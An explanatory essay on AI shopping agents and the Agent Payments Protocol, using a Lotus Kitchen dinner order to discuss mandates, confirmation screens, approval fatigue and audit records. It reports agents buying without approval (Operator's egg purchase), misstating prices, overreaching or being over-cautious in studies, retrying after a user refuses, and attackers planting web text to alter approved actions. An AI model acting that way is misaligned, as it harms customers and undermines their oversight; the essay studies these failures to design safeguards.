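       {"id": "second-bowl", "quantity": 1,
        "acceptable_items": [
          {"id": "bowl-plain", "title": "Bowl without avocado"}]}
     ]}
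  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "exp": "8:00 tonight"
}
```

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "GBP", "max": 3999},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": [{"id": "lotus", "name": "Lotus Kitchen"}]},
    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the checkout mandate above"}
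  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "exp": "8:00 tonight"
}
```

The maximum is 3,999 pence because the customer said "under £40", and a maximum of 4,000 would permit exactly £40. AP2 defines this maximum as a whole number in the currency's smallest unit, but the example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the example might write 39.99, which does not fit the definition. Software that followed the example would read 3999 as £3,999 instead of £39.99.

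The item list catches the mistake that the earlier checks missed, in which the agent orders two bowls with avocado. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* requires each entry in the list to match its own items in the order, with nothing left over on either side. It suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, which means finding how much can pass through a network of pipes with fixed capacities. Each entry can send one bowl, but only to a dish it accepts. The wrong order contains only one dish, the avocado bowl, which can receive two. The entry for the first bowl sends one there, but the entry for the second doesn't accept that dish. Only one of the two required bowls gets through, so the restaurant rejects the order.

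The flow method matters when the choices overlap. Suppose one entry accepts either bowl and the other accepts only the avocado bowl. A program that matched them one at a time might give the avocado bowl to the first entry and then wrongly reject a correct order. Maximum flow would give the avocado bowl to the second entry and accept the order.

This protection depends on the mandate being right, and the agent writes the mandate. A model that misreads "only one of the two bowls with avocado" could list two avocado bowls as the limit and order them, and every signature and check would succeed. The customer could then notice the error only on the trusted surface. Its software should show the limits in plain words, such as "one bowl with avocado, one without", because few customers would spot a mistake in an identifier.

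### Writing "no peanuts" into a mandate

The mandate above leaves out the customer's most important condition, "no peanuts". It uses both checkout limits available in version 0.2, one for shops and one for items, but neither can prohibit an ingredient. An item's title could include "no peanuts", but the check compares only identifiers.

The customer's agent could get the same effect by listing only dishes that are free of peanuts. This works if Lotus Kitchen has a separate identifier for each version of the bowl. Two yes-or-no choices, for avocado and peanuts, require four identifiers, and ten such choices require 1,024. Most menus record choices as options on a dish instead. If "no peanuts" is an option or a note to the kitchen, the agent could order the permitted bowl without it and still pass the item check.

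AP2 allows anyone to define a new limit, which needs a unique type, a schema (including which fields the agent may hide from a verifier) and an evaluation algorithm. An invented limit for allergens could look like this:

```
type:    example.excluded_allergens
schema:  allergens, a list of codes such as "peanuts"
         (the agent must show the whole list to the shop)

evaluate(order, allergens):
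    unsure = false
    for each item in order:
        record = shop's ingredient data for the item and its options
        if record contains any of allergens:
            return invalid_mandate
        if record is missing or incomplete:
            unsure = true
    if unsure: return unresolved_constraint
    return pass
```

The protocol can express "no peanuts" only through an extension, which works only at shops that implement it. Any other shop does not recognize the limit, so the check must fail and the customer has to come back, which is inconvenient but safe.

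The type and the schema are easy to write, but the line that reads the ingredient data is hard, because code can check Deliveroo's allergen codes but not a free-text description.

An allergy is also private medical information, so the limit belongs in the checkout mandate, which goes to the restaurant, not in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet and the card network. The protocol's privacy rules support this separation, since they require the agent to show each verifier only what that verifier needs.

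### Budgets that cover several orders

The verifier can check a limit on a single order by looking at that order alone, but to check a monthly budget it has to add the order to everything the agent has already spent under the mandate. Suppose the customer allows one Lotus Kitchen dinner a week and £120 a month in total. AP2 has a recurrence limit for the frequency and a budget limit for the total. Three dinners at £32.50 come to £97.50, and a fourth would bring the total to £130, so the verifier should refuse it.

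A single wallet that has a record of every payment can easily total the agent's spending. If the agent pays for two dinners from one wallet and two from another, each wallet may record only £65 and approve both dinners. The customer can avoid this by restricting the mandate to one card. Version 0.2 does not define a shared record of spending that several companies could consult.

EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework that is open for public comment until 30 September 2026. It describes "Intent Services" through which shops and payment companies could register what a customer authorised, look it up and keep its status current. The cases it addresses include recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. The draft is an early step towards a specification, so for now it is safest for customers to keep each budget with one provider.

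### Whether an order within the limits is acceptable

A shop or an operator could argue that an order within the customer's limits is acceptable by definition, because the customer chose the limits, saw them on a trusted screen and signed them. Nobody else can know what the customer privately hoped for, and a business cannot operate if it has to guess.

This rule is largely reasonable for the restaurant. If a mandate permits two bowls and the order contains those bowls, Lotus Kitchen should be able to start cooking. But this shows only that the agent had permission, not that it chose well, and the operator, whose model made the choice, cannot use the limits as a defence in the same way. A dinner of six puddings for £39 would meet a limit that specified only the restaurant and the amount, yet nobody who asked for dinner for two would accept it.

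AP2 makes the more modest claim that limits cap the damage even when a model chooses badly or an attacker misleads it. This holds for money if the wallet enforces the limit and the agent cannot use the mandate twice. Under the Lotus Kitchen payment mandate, the buyer can lose at most £39.99. The claim does not hold for health, because a £13 bowl with peanuts is within the price limit and could still seriously harm someone with a peanut allergy.

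Tighter limits help, but they also block good orders. If delivery takes the total 50p over a £40 limit, the agent can't order the dinner, even if the customer would happily pay the extra. Listing exact dishes stops the agent from buying the puddings, but also from accepting a sensible substitute when the kitchen runs out of something. A customer cannot foresee every such case, and trying to cover them all in the mandate would take longer than ordering the food.

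Sebastian Heyneman's request for a speaking slot in Davos stated a goal but no price. The slot his agent arranged had a $30,000 fee, and nothing in the CBS News account suggests that this exceeded a limit he had stated. On the view that anything within the limits is acceptable, the agent did its job.

Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, the company behind the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a request gives the AI conflicting instructions. If so, a better-worded request might have helped, but a spending limit in code would have blocked any payment above the ceiling, however the model resolved the conflict. Lee does not yet recommend using agents for shopping.

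A mandate would not automatically have protected Heyneman, because AP2 makes the amount limit optional and its verification rules do not reject an open payment mandate that lacks one. An operator can fix this by treating a missing amount as zero. The agent could then find the speaking slot and report its price, but would have no authority to accept.

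## When the customer has to approve an order

An agent that lacks the authority to place an order by itself needs confirmation, which is the customer's approval of that specific order. People sometimes treat three other controls as confirmation.

| Control | At Lotus Kitchen | What the person deciding can see |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | "Order us dinner every Friday" | The kind of order, but not this Friday's dishes or prices |
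| Spending limit | Under £40 in all | The most the dinner can cost, but not what it will be |
| Review by the shop's staff | An employee reads the order before the kitchen starts | The order and the menu, but at most the customer's words |
| Confirmation | The customer approves two particular bowls for £32.50 | The finished order |

Only the customer knows what they wanted, and confirmation is the only one of these controls that shows them the finished order. A single screen can offer more than one control. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give AI assistants permission, notes that the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or grant wider permission for a session or longer. Similarly, a customer ordering from Lotus Kitchen could press "place this order" to confirm that order or "always allow Lotus Kitchen" to create a standing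 instruction.

### Hidden staff review at Presto

Staff can catch errors that a customer would miss, such as an order for a dish the kitchen can no longer make. They can also do far more of an AI system's work than outsiders realise. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the system worked.

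The first version of Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India used the text to enter every order. From June 2023 Presto piloted a version that could complete some orders by itself, but workers still entered about 70% of orders until at least December. Meanwhile, Presto had told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, though one executive complained internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own employees.

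Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and The D&O Diary reports that it paid no civil penalty. The case concerned what Presto told investors, not whether it got meals wrong. But a restaurant choosing an ordering agent also has reason to care who does the work. If hidden workers correct the orders, the accuracy figure describes the workers and the software together, and it no longer applies when the company removes the workers to save money.

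Even careful reviewers cannot confirm an order for the customer. An employee who saw the original message could notice that both Lotus Kitchen bowls have avocado, but would not know whether the customer's companion would like peanuts.

### OpenAI's confirmations from Operator to ChatGPT Wallet

Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, used websites through its own browser. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company first ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes, and the other five were harder to undo or potentially severe, including a wrong item in a food delivery.

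OpenAI's main remedy was to have the model ask the user before it finalised an action such as a purchase. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. They depended on the same model that might make the mistake, and on 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked for a needed confirmation 92% of the time on average. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the model's instructions, which a security researcher had extracted. They told the model to ask before submitting a purchase but not before adding items to a cart.

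In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without asking the customer to approve the order. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, had asked it to find the cheapest dozen he could have delivered, and had logged it in to grocery services where he had saved his credit cards. In his account, reprinted by the NZ Herald, he walked away from his computer and then got an alert from his card's app. Operator had bought a dozen eggs on Instacart for $13.19, although it had already found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43, the amount recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and that its safeguards had fallen short.

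A new model for Operator followed in May. OpenAI (2025) reported that the model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that needed it, including every financial transaction in the test set. The company did not say how many transactions the set contained, so the perfect score gives little idea of how often the model would fail to ask in use. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which built on Operator's controls, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A spokesperson told Sherwood News that OpenAI had trained this agent to ask before making online purchases and, for now, to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking.

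OpenAI's later checkout products rely less on the model's training. OpenAI says Instant Checkout's payment tokens worked only for merchants and amounts the user had permitted. According to a PayPal guide, customers who pay with PayPal in ChatGPT approve the payment and shipping details in PayPal's own interface. ChatGPT Wallet gets no token until the customer approves, so a model that fails to ask cannot pay with the wallet. The model might still be able to pay with a card saved in a shop account, as Operator did, so a customer who wants the wallet's protection should keep other cards out of the agent's reach.

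When Instant Checkout launched, Fortune expected that users might one day let an AI model buy things without checking with them first. OpenAI now plans to let customers give approval in advance, so they would no longer see the finished order before the agent places it.

### What pressing "confirm" establishes

When a confirmed order turns out wrong, the shop or the agent's operator can argue that the customer pressed "confirm", so the order is the customer's. This argument depends on four premises:

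1. The software built the approval screen from the payload it was going to send.
2. The screen showed everything that mattered to the customer.
3. The customer read it.
4. Nothing changed between the approval and the order.

The argument is strong if all four are true, and a customer who then changes their mind about the tofu has little reason to complain. But if any of them is false, the customer may have approved a different order from the one that arrived. What the law counts as consent is a separate question about who pays.

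The first premise fails when the model writes the text on the approval screen. Suppose the payload contains two avocado bowls for £34.00. The model has the customer's message in its input, so it may well summarise the order as "two bowls, one with avocado, no peanuts". The customer approves what they asked for, but the restaurant makes what is in the payload. The model may also misread a fact and repeat the error in its summary. Operator told Fowler that his eggs had cost $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. On another task, it reported that an internet plan cost $13 a month when the page showed a price $13 below his current one.

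An attacker can exploit the same weakness by planting text in a web page to influence both the summary and the order. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the software executes.

Ordinary code should therefore draw the screen from the checked payload, as the Agent Payments Protocol requires of its trusted surface. If the payload contains two avocado bowls, the screen shows two avocado bowls, and the customer has a chance to notice. For the correct order, the screen could look like this:

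```
You asked for: "Dinner for two from Lotus Kitchen, under £40
in all. No peanuts for me, and only one of the two bowls
with avocado."
```

1 bowl   avocado, NO PEANUTS             £14.50
1 bowl   no avocado, NO PEANUTS          £13.00
Delivery                                  £3.50
Service                                   £1.50
Total                                    £32.50

Deliver to: home
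Restaurant's answer about the sauce: no peanuts

[ Place this order ]    [ Change it ]
```

Code can copy the customer's message onto the approval screen without interpreting it, so the customer can compare the request with the result. A model may explain an order more clearly than a template can. For example, only the model is likely to explain that it left peanuts out of both bowls because it didn't know who would eat which. It can explain this in the chat before the screen appears, while code alone controls the items, the prices and the approve button.

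The second premise depends on what the designer includes in the approval request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products only asked "Allow this action?" with no context, which left users guessing. Instant Checkout did better, with an approval step that covered the merchant, product, amount and payment method, according to CX Network's *ChatGPT's "Instant Checkout" lets shoppers buy inside chat*. A dinner order also needs the options, the allergy information and the address. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) argues that a signed mandate proves that the customer authorised the purchase, but not that they would have done so with full information. It also proposes showing customers the alternatives, any material changes and the reasons for the choice.

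Showing all of this makes the third premise less likely to hold, since a longer screen takes longer to read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites earlier research which found that few phone users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, or understood them, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. The research also found that a warning's design strongly affected whether it worked. A dinner screen should therefore keep routine details short and put anything unusual first, such as a substituted dish or a price close to the limit.

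The fourth premise is safe only if the shop's software repeats its checks just before it accepts the order.

A confirmation is good evidence that the customer accepted whatever the screen displayed clearly and the customer could judge, such as the number of avocado bowls, but poor evidence that they accepted anything the screen left out or got wrong. For example, a customer who approves "bowl with house sauce" has not accepted the risk of peanuts in the sauce.

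The agent also has to interpret a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user denies permission, which can feel like overreach when the user objected to the task itself. If the customer presses "change it" on the Lotus Kitchen order, the agent should ask what is wrong rather than try another restaurant.

### Asking about every order or only the exceptions

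A customer could approve every order, or only those that a rule flags as unusual. The main argument against requiring approval for every order is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without much thought after seeing many of them.

Most of the evidence that user approval can fail as a safeguard comes from programming and file management. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents that work with files, and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it.

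An agent ordering dinner has much less reason to ask hundreds of questions. It can fill the basket freely, as Operator's instructions allowed, and ask once about the finished order. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes a similar remedy, in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Approval fatigue is a more serious concern if the same agent also buys the household's groceries, train tickets and birthday presents.

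*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to ask a person only about exceptions. The software first blocks anything covered by a "deny" rule, then approves anything covered by an "allow" rule, and sends the rest to a person. The rules depend on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. For Lotus Kitchen, the software could block any dish with a recorded allergen, automatically repeat last Friday's order at the same price, and ask about everything else. But the software can classify an order wrongly. For example, if the kitchen has changed its sauce since last Friday, the software would still repeat the order without asking.

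Someone also has to write the rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offered only one alternative to asking the user, which was to have a language model review the actions. The user may have little or no control over this model. Customers could write their own rules instead.

### Yan's test of rules that users write themselves

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as clearing an inbox and travelling to an airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. Yan counts the other seven, which went beyond the tasks, as overreach. They included adding $12 of travel insurance and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

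One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
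|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automatic reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Their rules also did not reliably save time.

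The rules did little because participants mostly declined to decide in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. In this group, 148 cases of overreach went ahead, 133 because the participant approved them when asked and 15 because of an "allow" rule.

Yan cannot say why this group approved more often. Part of the reason may be that people who chose "never" stopped receiving requests, so only the more permissive participants answered them. But this can't explain the higher approval rate for purchases, because 31 of the group's 35 members chose "ask" for spending. Even if the other four had all refused the insurance, 19 of the 35 (54%) would have approved it, compared with 35% of the people who were asked to approve every action.

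The group with the most requests blocked the most overreach, which doesn't fit a simple account of fatigue. But a session of about 11 minutes is probably too short to tire anyone, and no real money was at stake. Approving an action outside the task isn't necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have wanted the insurance. The study does show that a request for approval is a weak safeguard. Under the automatic reviewer, participants were asked to approve every case of overreach, and they approved 46%. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported a high degree of control.

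### *Preference Is Not Permission*

Customers who will not write rules might still reveal them through their decisions. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), who work at the research arm of the Japanese online fashion retailer ZOZO, studied where people draw the line between letting an agent buy and wanting it to ask first, whether models respect that line and whether software can learn it. As part of their motivation, they cite a survey of 25,590 people from a news report about the consultancy Accenture. In the survey, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously.

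The researchers built their test from real reviews of clothing and hotels. Each case describes a shopper with a known concern, such as shoes that are too narrow, and a product that the agent could buy. In the favourable version, the product suits the shopper's taste, the description resolves the concern, the shopper can return the product, the price is normal, and there is no rush. The other versions make one of these conditions worse, or sometimes two. There are 15 shoppers with 18 versions each, for a total of 270 cases.

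Fifteen annotators imagined themselves as the shopper and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. One annotator judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each. Sixteen language models then decided what to do in the same kinds of case, under five instructions that ranged from buying only when confident to buying without bothering the customer.

Even in the favourable version, annotators did not allow automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers. They asked for confirmation in 33 and ruled out buying in four. They allowed automatic purchase in the other 26. Many people therefore want to approve an order even when the product suits the customer perfectly.

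The models responded to some warning signs and largely ignored others, as the table shows. The figures are averages over the sixteen models. Adding an item to a cart counts as a purchase, but in the main run 97% of purchases reached at least the checkout.

| Change to the case | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Product information missing or contradictory (fashion) | All held back under the most cautious instruction; 60% of decisions held back under the most permissive |
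| Poor match to the shopper's taste | Bought in 89% of cases |
| No returns (fashion) | Held back in 92% of cases under the most cautious instruction, 17% under the most permissive |
| Price between 12% and 90% of the stated budget | Bought in 91% to 99% of cases under the three more permissive instructions |
| Price at 120% of the stated budget | Bought in 0.4% of cases |

The last two rows support stating a budget, since purchases almost stopped once the price exceeded it. A limit in code would have stopped the remaining 0.4%. The models were less reliable when information was missing or contradictory. In 60% of the purchases made under those conditions, the model had itself reported the problem.

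To compare the models with people, Shimizu and colleagues scored both on the annotators' three-level scale. A model that bought automatically when an annotator wanted confirmation overreached by one level. A model that declined when the annotator would have allowed automatic purchase was over-cautious by two. Under the most permissive instruction, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and two open models averaged more than 0.85 levels of overreach and at most 0.12 of over-caution. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models overreached least, but their average over-caution was as high as 0.61. The models almost never chose the middle option of asking the customer.

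### A separate check and personal policy cards

Shimizu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a second, cheaper model that judged only whether the product information settled the shopper's concern. If the information did not settle it, the software asked a question instead of making the purchase. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, the software asked 181 questions, whereas asking about every purchase would have required 657.

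That reduction in questions is less impressive than it looks. The check added no questions in the favourable version, even though more than half of the annotators' answers there did not allow automatic purchase, so some of the questions it avoided were ones people wanted. The check's task was also easy, because the researchers had deliberately removed or contradicted the evidence it looked for.

For the second remedy, software turned each annotator's answers into a policy card, a short list of conditions for asking or buying. In cases where the annotator had not allowed automatic buying, the models bought automatically 39% to 87% of the time without the card and 11% to 48% of the time with it in the prompt.

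| Model | Unauthorised purchases without a card | With a card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All sixteen models improved, but the cards also made them miss 36% of the purchases the annotator would have allowed, up from 15%. The researchers tested each card on the same cases they had used to write it, so the improvement shows that models can follow a card, not that a card will suit new purchases. Even the best model bought without authority in about one in nine of the cases where it should have held back, too often for a card to replace an approval step in code.

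The rates are uncertain. The annotators played shoppers with assigned profiles and risked no money. They came from the researchers' own network, and two of the fifteen were authors who supplied 30% of the answers, although excluding them changed the main results little. Agreement among the annotators was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shimizu and colleagues attribute much of this to real differences between people, but they never asked anyone the same question twice, so some of it could be inconsistency. The product information was synthetic, and no model could hold a conversation. In the test without cards, the developer's prompt instructed the agent to complete the purchase and not to contact the user unless truly necessary, so some of the overreach came from following instructions.

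The best evidence for personal differences is that software could predict an annotator's answers from that person's other answers. After 30 to 40 answers, it correctly predicted whether the person would allow automatic purchase in a median of 79% of new cases. Always guessing each person's more common answer was right 68% of the time on average, so the gain was modest. The predictions did not carry over from one kind of shopping to another. For the annotator who judged every case, software trained on clothes and tested on hotels, or the reverse, was right 31% to 32% of the time, no better than picking one of the three options at random.

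An agent that has learned when a customer wants to approve shoe orders therefore has very little basis for predicting when they will want to approve dinner orders. Collecting 30 to 40 decisions would take seven to nine months at one Lotus Kitchen order a week, and the agent should ask every time until then. The customer could instead judge 40 made-up dinner orders in one sitting. But when Yan asked participants about the same actions in advance, their answers matched the eventual outcomes only about three-quarters of the time.

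## Records of an order and what they prove

When an approved order arrives wrong, whoever investigates can't rely on people to remember, a week later, exactly what the approval screen displayed. They need an audit record, which is a set of documents that software saves during the order and protects against later changes, so that an outsider can reconstruct what each participant asked for, saw, decided and did.

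Developers keep debugging logs to find faults in their own software and can shorten or delete them whenever they like, so these logs are not audit records. A receipt belongs in the audit record but covers only the outcome. For example, Lotus Kitchen's receipt can show that the restaurant accepted an order, but not why the order had two avocado bowls.

The model's explanation of an order is even weaker evidence. If the customer asks the agent why it ordered two avocado bowls, the model writes a new answer from whatever text is then in its input. The answer may be right, but it may also repeat the original mistake, so an investigator should treat it as a lead to check.

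### What to keep

| Record | Question it answers | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's messages and settings | What did the customer ask for? | The agent's operator |
| Retrieved menu entries, with their version and the time | What information did the model have about the dishes? | The agent's operator |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Which system wrote the order? | The agent's operator |
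| The payload exactly as the model wrote it | How did the model interpret the request? | The agent's operator |
| Each validator decision, with the rule and the data | Which checks ran, and did they change anything? | Whoever runs the validator |
| The approval screen and the customer's response | What did the customer see and accept? | The agent's operator or the wallet |
| Mandates | What could the agent buy and pay? | The agent's operator, the restaurant, the payment companies |
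| Receipts | Did the order and the payment go through? | The agent's operator, the restaurant, the payment companies |
| The kitchen's ticket | What did the restaurant set out to cook? | The restaurant |

Saving only the customer's message and rerunning the model if a dispute arises is unreliable, because the software often picks the model's words partly at random, and the operator may have replaced the model since. A link to the menu is also unreliable, because it opens the current menu rather than the one at the time of the order.

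The validator's entries need similar detail. An entry that contains only "passed" does not show whether the allergen rule ran or skipped a dish with no ingredient data. For approvals, the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) similarly advises that a checkbox or voice prompt is not enough, and that the record must establish what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions.

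### Two bowls with avocado

Suppose a customer asks for avocado in one of two bowls, but the Lotus Kitchen dinner arrives with avocado in both. The investigator can count the avocado bowls in each record and look for the point where the number changes from one to two.

| Where the fault lies | Model's payload | Payload after validation | Approval screen | Kitchen's ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
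| Validator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Approval screen, after a model error | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the model misread "only one of the two bowls" and the customer missed the mistake on the screen. The validator's entries show whether it had a limit of one avocado bowl. If it did and still let the order through, the validator is faulty too. If it didn't, it had nothing to compare the order with.

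A validator should never change a dish's options, but a badly written one might merge two lines for the same dish and copy the avocado to both. Unless the operator saved the model's original payload, the second row would look exactly like the first, and the developers would try to fix the wrong component.

The third row contains two faults. The model ordered the second avocado bowl, and the screen hid it by showing the model's summary instead of the payload.

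If every record lists one avocado bowl, the mistake probably happened in the kitchen. The investigator has to infer this by elimination, because no software record shows the food itself. A photograph of the dinner would be better evidence, and without one the restaurant may reasonably wonder whether the customer is right.

The amount on the customer's card statement can also help show where the second avocado came from. If the catalogue prices were right, a charge of £34.00 means that the second avocado was in the order before the payment, and a charge of £32.50 suggests that the restaurant added it.

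### How mandates and receipts fit together

Most of these records belong to the agent's operator, who could alter them after a complaint. The Agent Payments Protocol links some of them with hashes, which makes changes to them detectable. In the diagram, each arrow means "contains a hash of".

```
checkout receipt --> checkout mandate --> signed checkout
payment receipt  --> payment mandate  --> signed checkout
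```

The signed checkout is the restaurant's statement of the dishes and the total. If Lotus Kitchen later changed its copy from one avocado bowl to two, the copy's hash would no longer match the hash in the mandate.

To check the documents in a dispute, AP2 requires an investigator to:

1. verify the checkout mandate as the restaurant should have done, including any limits the customer set
2. calculate the hash of the signed checkout afresh
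3. confirm that the checkout receipt contains the hash of the final checkout mandate
4. verify the payment mandate against the same checkout
5. confirm that the payment receipt contains the hash of the final payment mandate

In the avocado dispute, these checks show whether the mistake happened at the restaurant or before the order reached it. If the signed checkout lists one avocado bowl, the restaurant departed from the order. If it lists two, the restaurant made what it agreed to make. Step 1 could still show that the restaurant was at fault, because it should have rejected the order if the limit was one avocado bowl.

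The documents contain only the finished order, so they don't show which parts of it came from the model and which from the validator or the approval screen. The investigator needs the operator's other records to determine that.

Someone also has to collect the documents, because a bank or wallet may have only the payment mandate, which does not list the dishes. The protocol's designers suggest that the transaction number in the payment mandate could one day be used to request the checkout mandate automatically, but version 0.2 does not define how.

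### Whether a signed mandate proves intent

AP2 describes the combined documents as a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction", meaning that nobody who signed them can credibly deny it later. They do not necessarily prove what the customer intended, even though the customer saw the order on a trusted screen and approved it with a fingerprint, and the hashes show that nothing has changed since.

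The signed mandate is good evidence against a customer who denies ordering from Lotus Kitchen or claims to have agreed to a lower total. It is weaker evidence of what the customer saw, because the signature covers the mandate's data and not the image on the screen. The investigator has to trust that the screen displayed the data correctly and, if the operator signed for the customer, that the operator asked the customer first.

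None of the five checks compares the order with the customer's original sentence, so a mandate that the model got wrong still passes them all. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gives Developers New Tools to Accelerate Agentic Commerce*, Visa executive Birwadker describes a similar case, where an agent buys a blue bag instead of a black one. He argues that standardised data must show what happened. It can do so only if the word "black" is in the record. If the agent reduced the request to "a bag under $100", the blue bag will be consistent with every later document.

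Even a record that proves exactly what both sides said may not settle a dispute, because the dispute may be about something neither of them mentioned. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight meeting every condition the traveller set, but with only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller can object that a usable ticket was an implicit condition.

In *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, FBT Gibbons expects many disputes in which the customer gave the agent access but objects to what it bought, such as the wrong replacement filter at double the price. A signature proves that the customer gave access, which nobody denies in these disputes.

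### Visa's requirements for agent providers

Visa has begun to require companies that run AI payment agents to keep records. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, a provider must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and preserve records and the details of each transaction.

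FBT Gibbons adds that Visa's Core Rules require identity verification under the specifications of Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's set of services for purchases by agents. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents at the time of the article. The article discloses that its authors used generative AI to prepare it.

Visa's developer documentation describes verification in more detail than it describes records. An agent must be in Visa's registry so that Visa can validate its signatures. The customer consents to a purchase instruction with a passkey, a login credential tied to a device. If the passkey setup fails, the agent cannot create an instruction unless Visa has specifically approved it to do so without a passkey.

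According to its product page, Visa then checks the agent's request for payment credentials against the customer's instruction, and later checks the shop's request for payment against the agent's request. Visa says there that the product is still in development and that features may vary by market.

The agent asks for credentials for a specific shop and amount. If the customer has approved £34.00 at Lotus Kitchen, an order for two avocado bowls at that price would presumably match on both. Even matching the shop takes work, because the agent and the restaurant's bank may use different identifiers for Lotus Kitchen, and Visa notes that someone must link them.

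The enrolment instructions require the agent to save identifiers for the card's token and the passkey. The agent must also record every extra identity check made through another channel, such as the bank's app or a phone call, and be able to match each result to the right attempt. These records help to establish who approved a payment, but they contain nothing about the dishes. Visa's consulting arm acknowledges part of this gap, writing that purchases made without a person present need new models for verifiable signatures of intent and structured data about the basket.

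### Srivastava's shared event timeline

In a dispute, the agent's operator, the restaurant and the payment companies may produce logs that contradict each other. Srivastava (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce*, proposes a shared timeline that no single company could rewrite. Each company's software turns every event, such as an authorisation or a payment, into a hash:

```
event hash = SHA-256(transaction, event type, participant,
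                     time, hash of the details)
```

Every 60 seconds, the software gathers the new hashes into a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. For four events A to D:

```
root = H( H(A, B), H(C, D) )
```

It publishes the root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and nobody can practically rewrite. To prove later that event A was in the batch, a company supplies A, the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D. Anyone can recompute the root from these and compare it with the published one. The proof stays short because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of events but adds only one hash. For 50,000 events, a proof needs 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

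Srivastava tested only the Merkle tree, using invented events on a laptop. Building a tree took 0.89 milliseconds for 1,000 events and 47 milliseconds for 50,000. Checking one event took at most 0.0123 milliseconds, and all 500 checks of genuine events succeeded. The paper reports no test with altered events, several companies or a live blockchain. The calculations are fast, but even a plain search through all 50,000 entries took only 0.12 milliseconds, so speed was already little obstacle to settling a dispute about an order.

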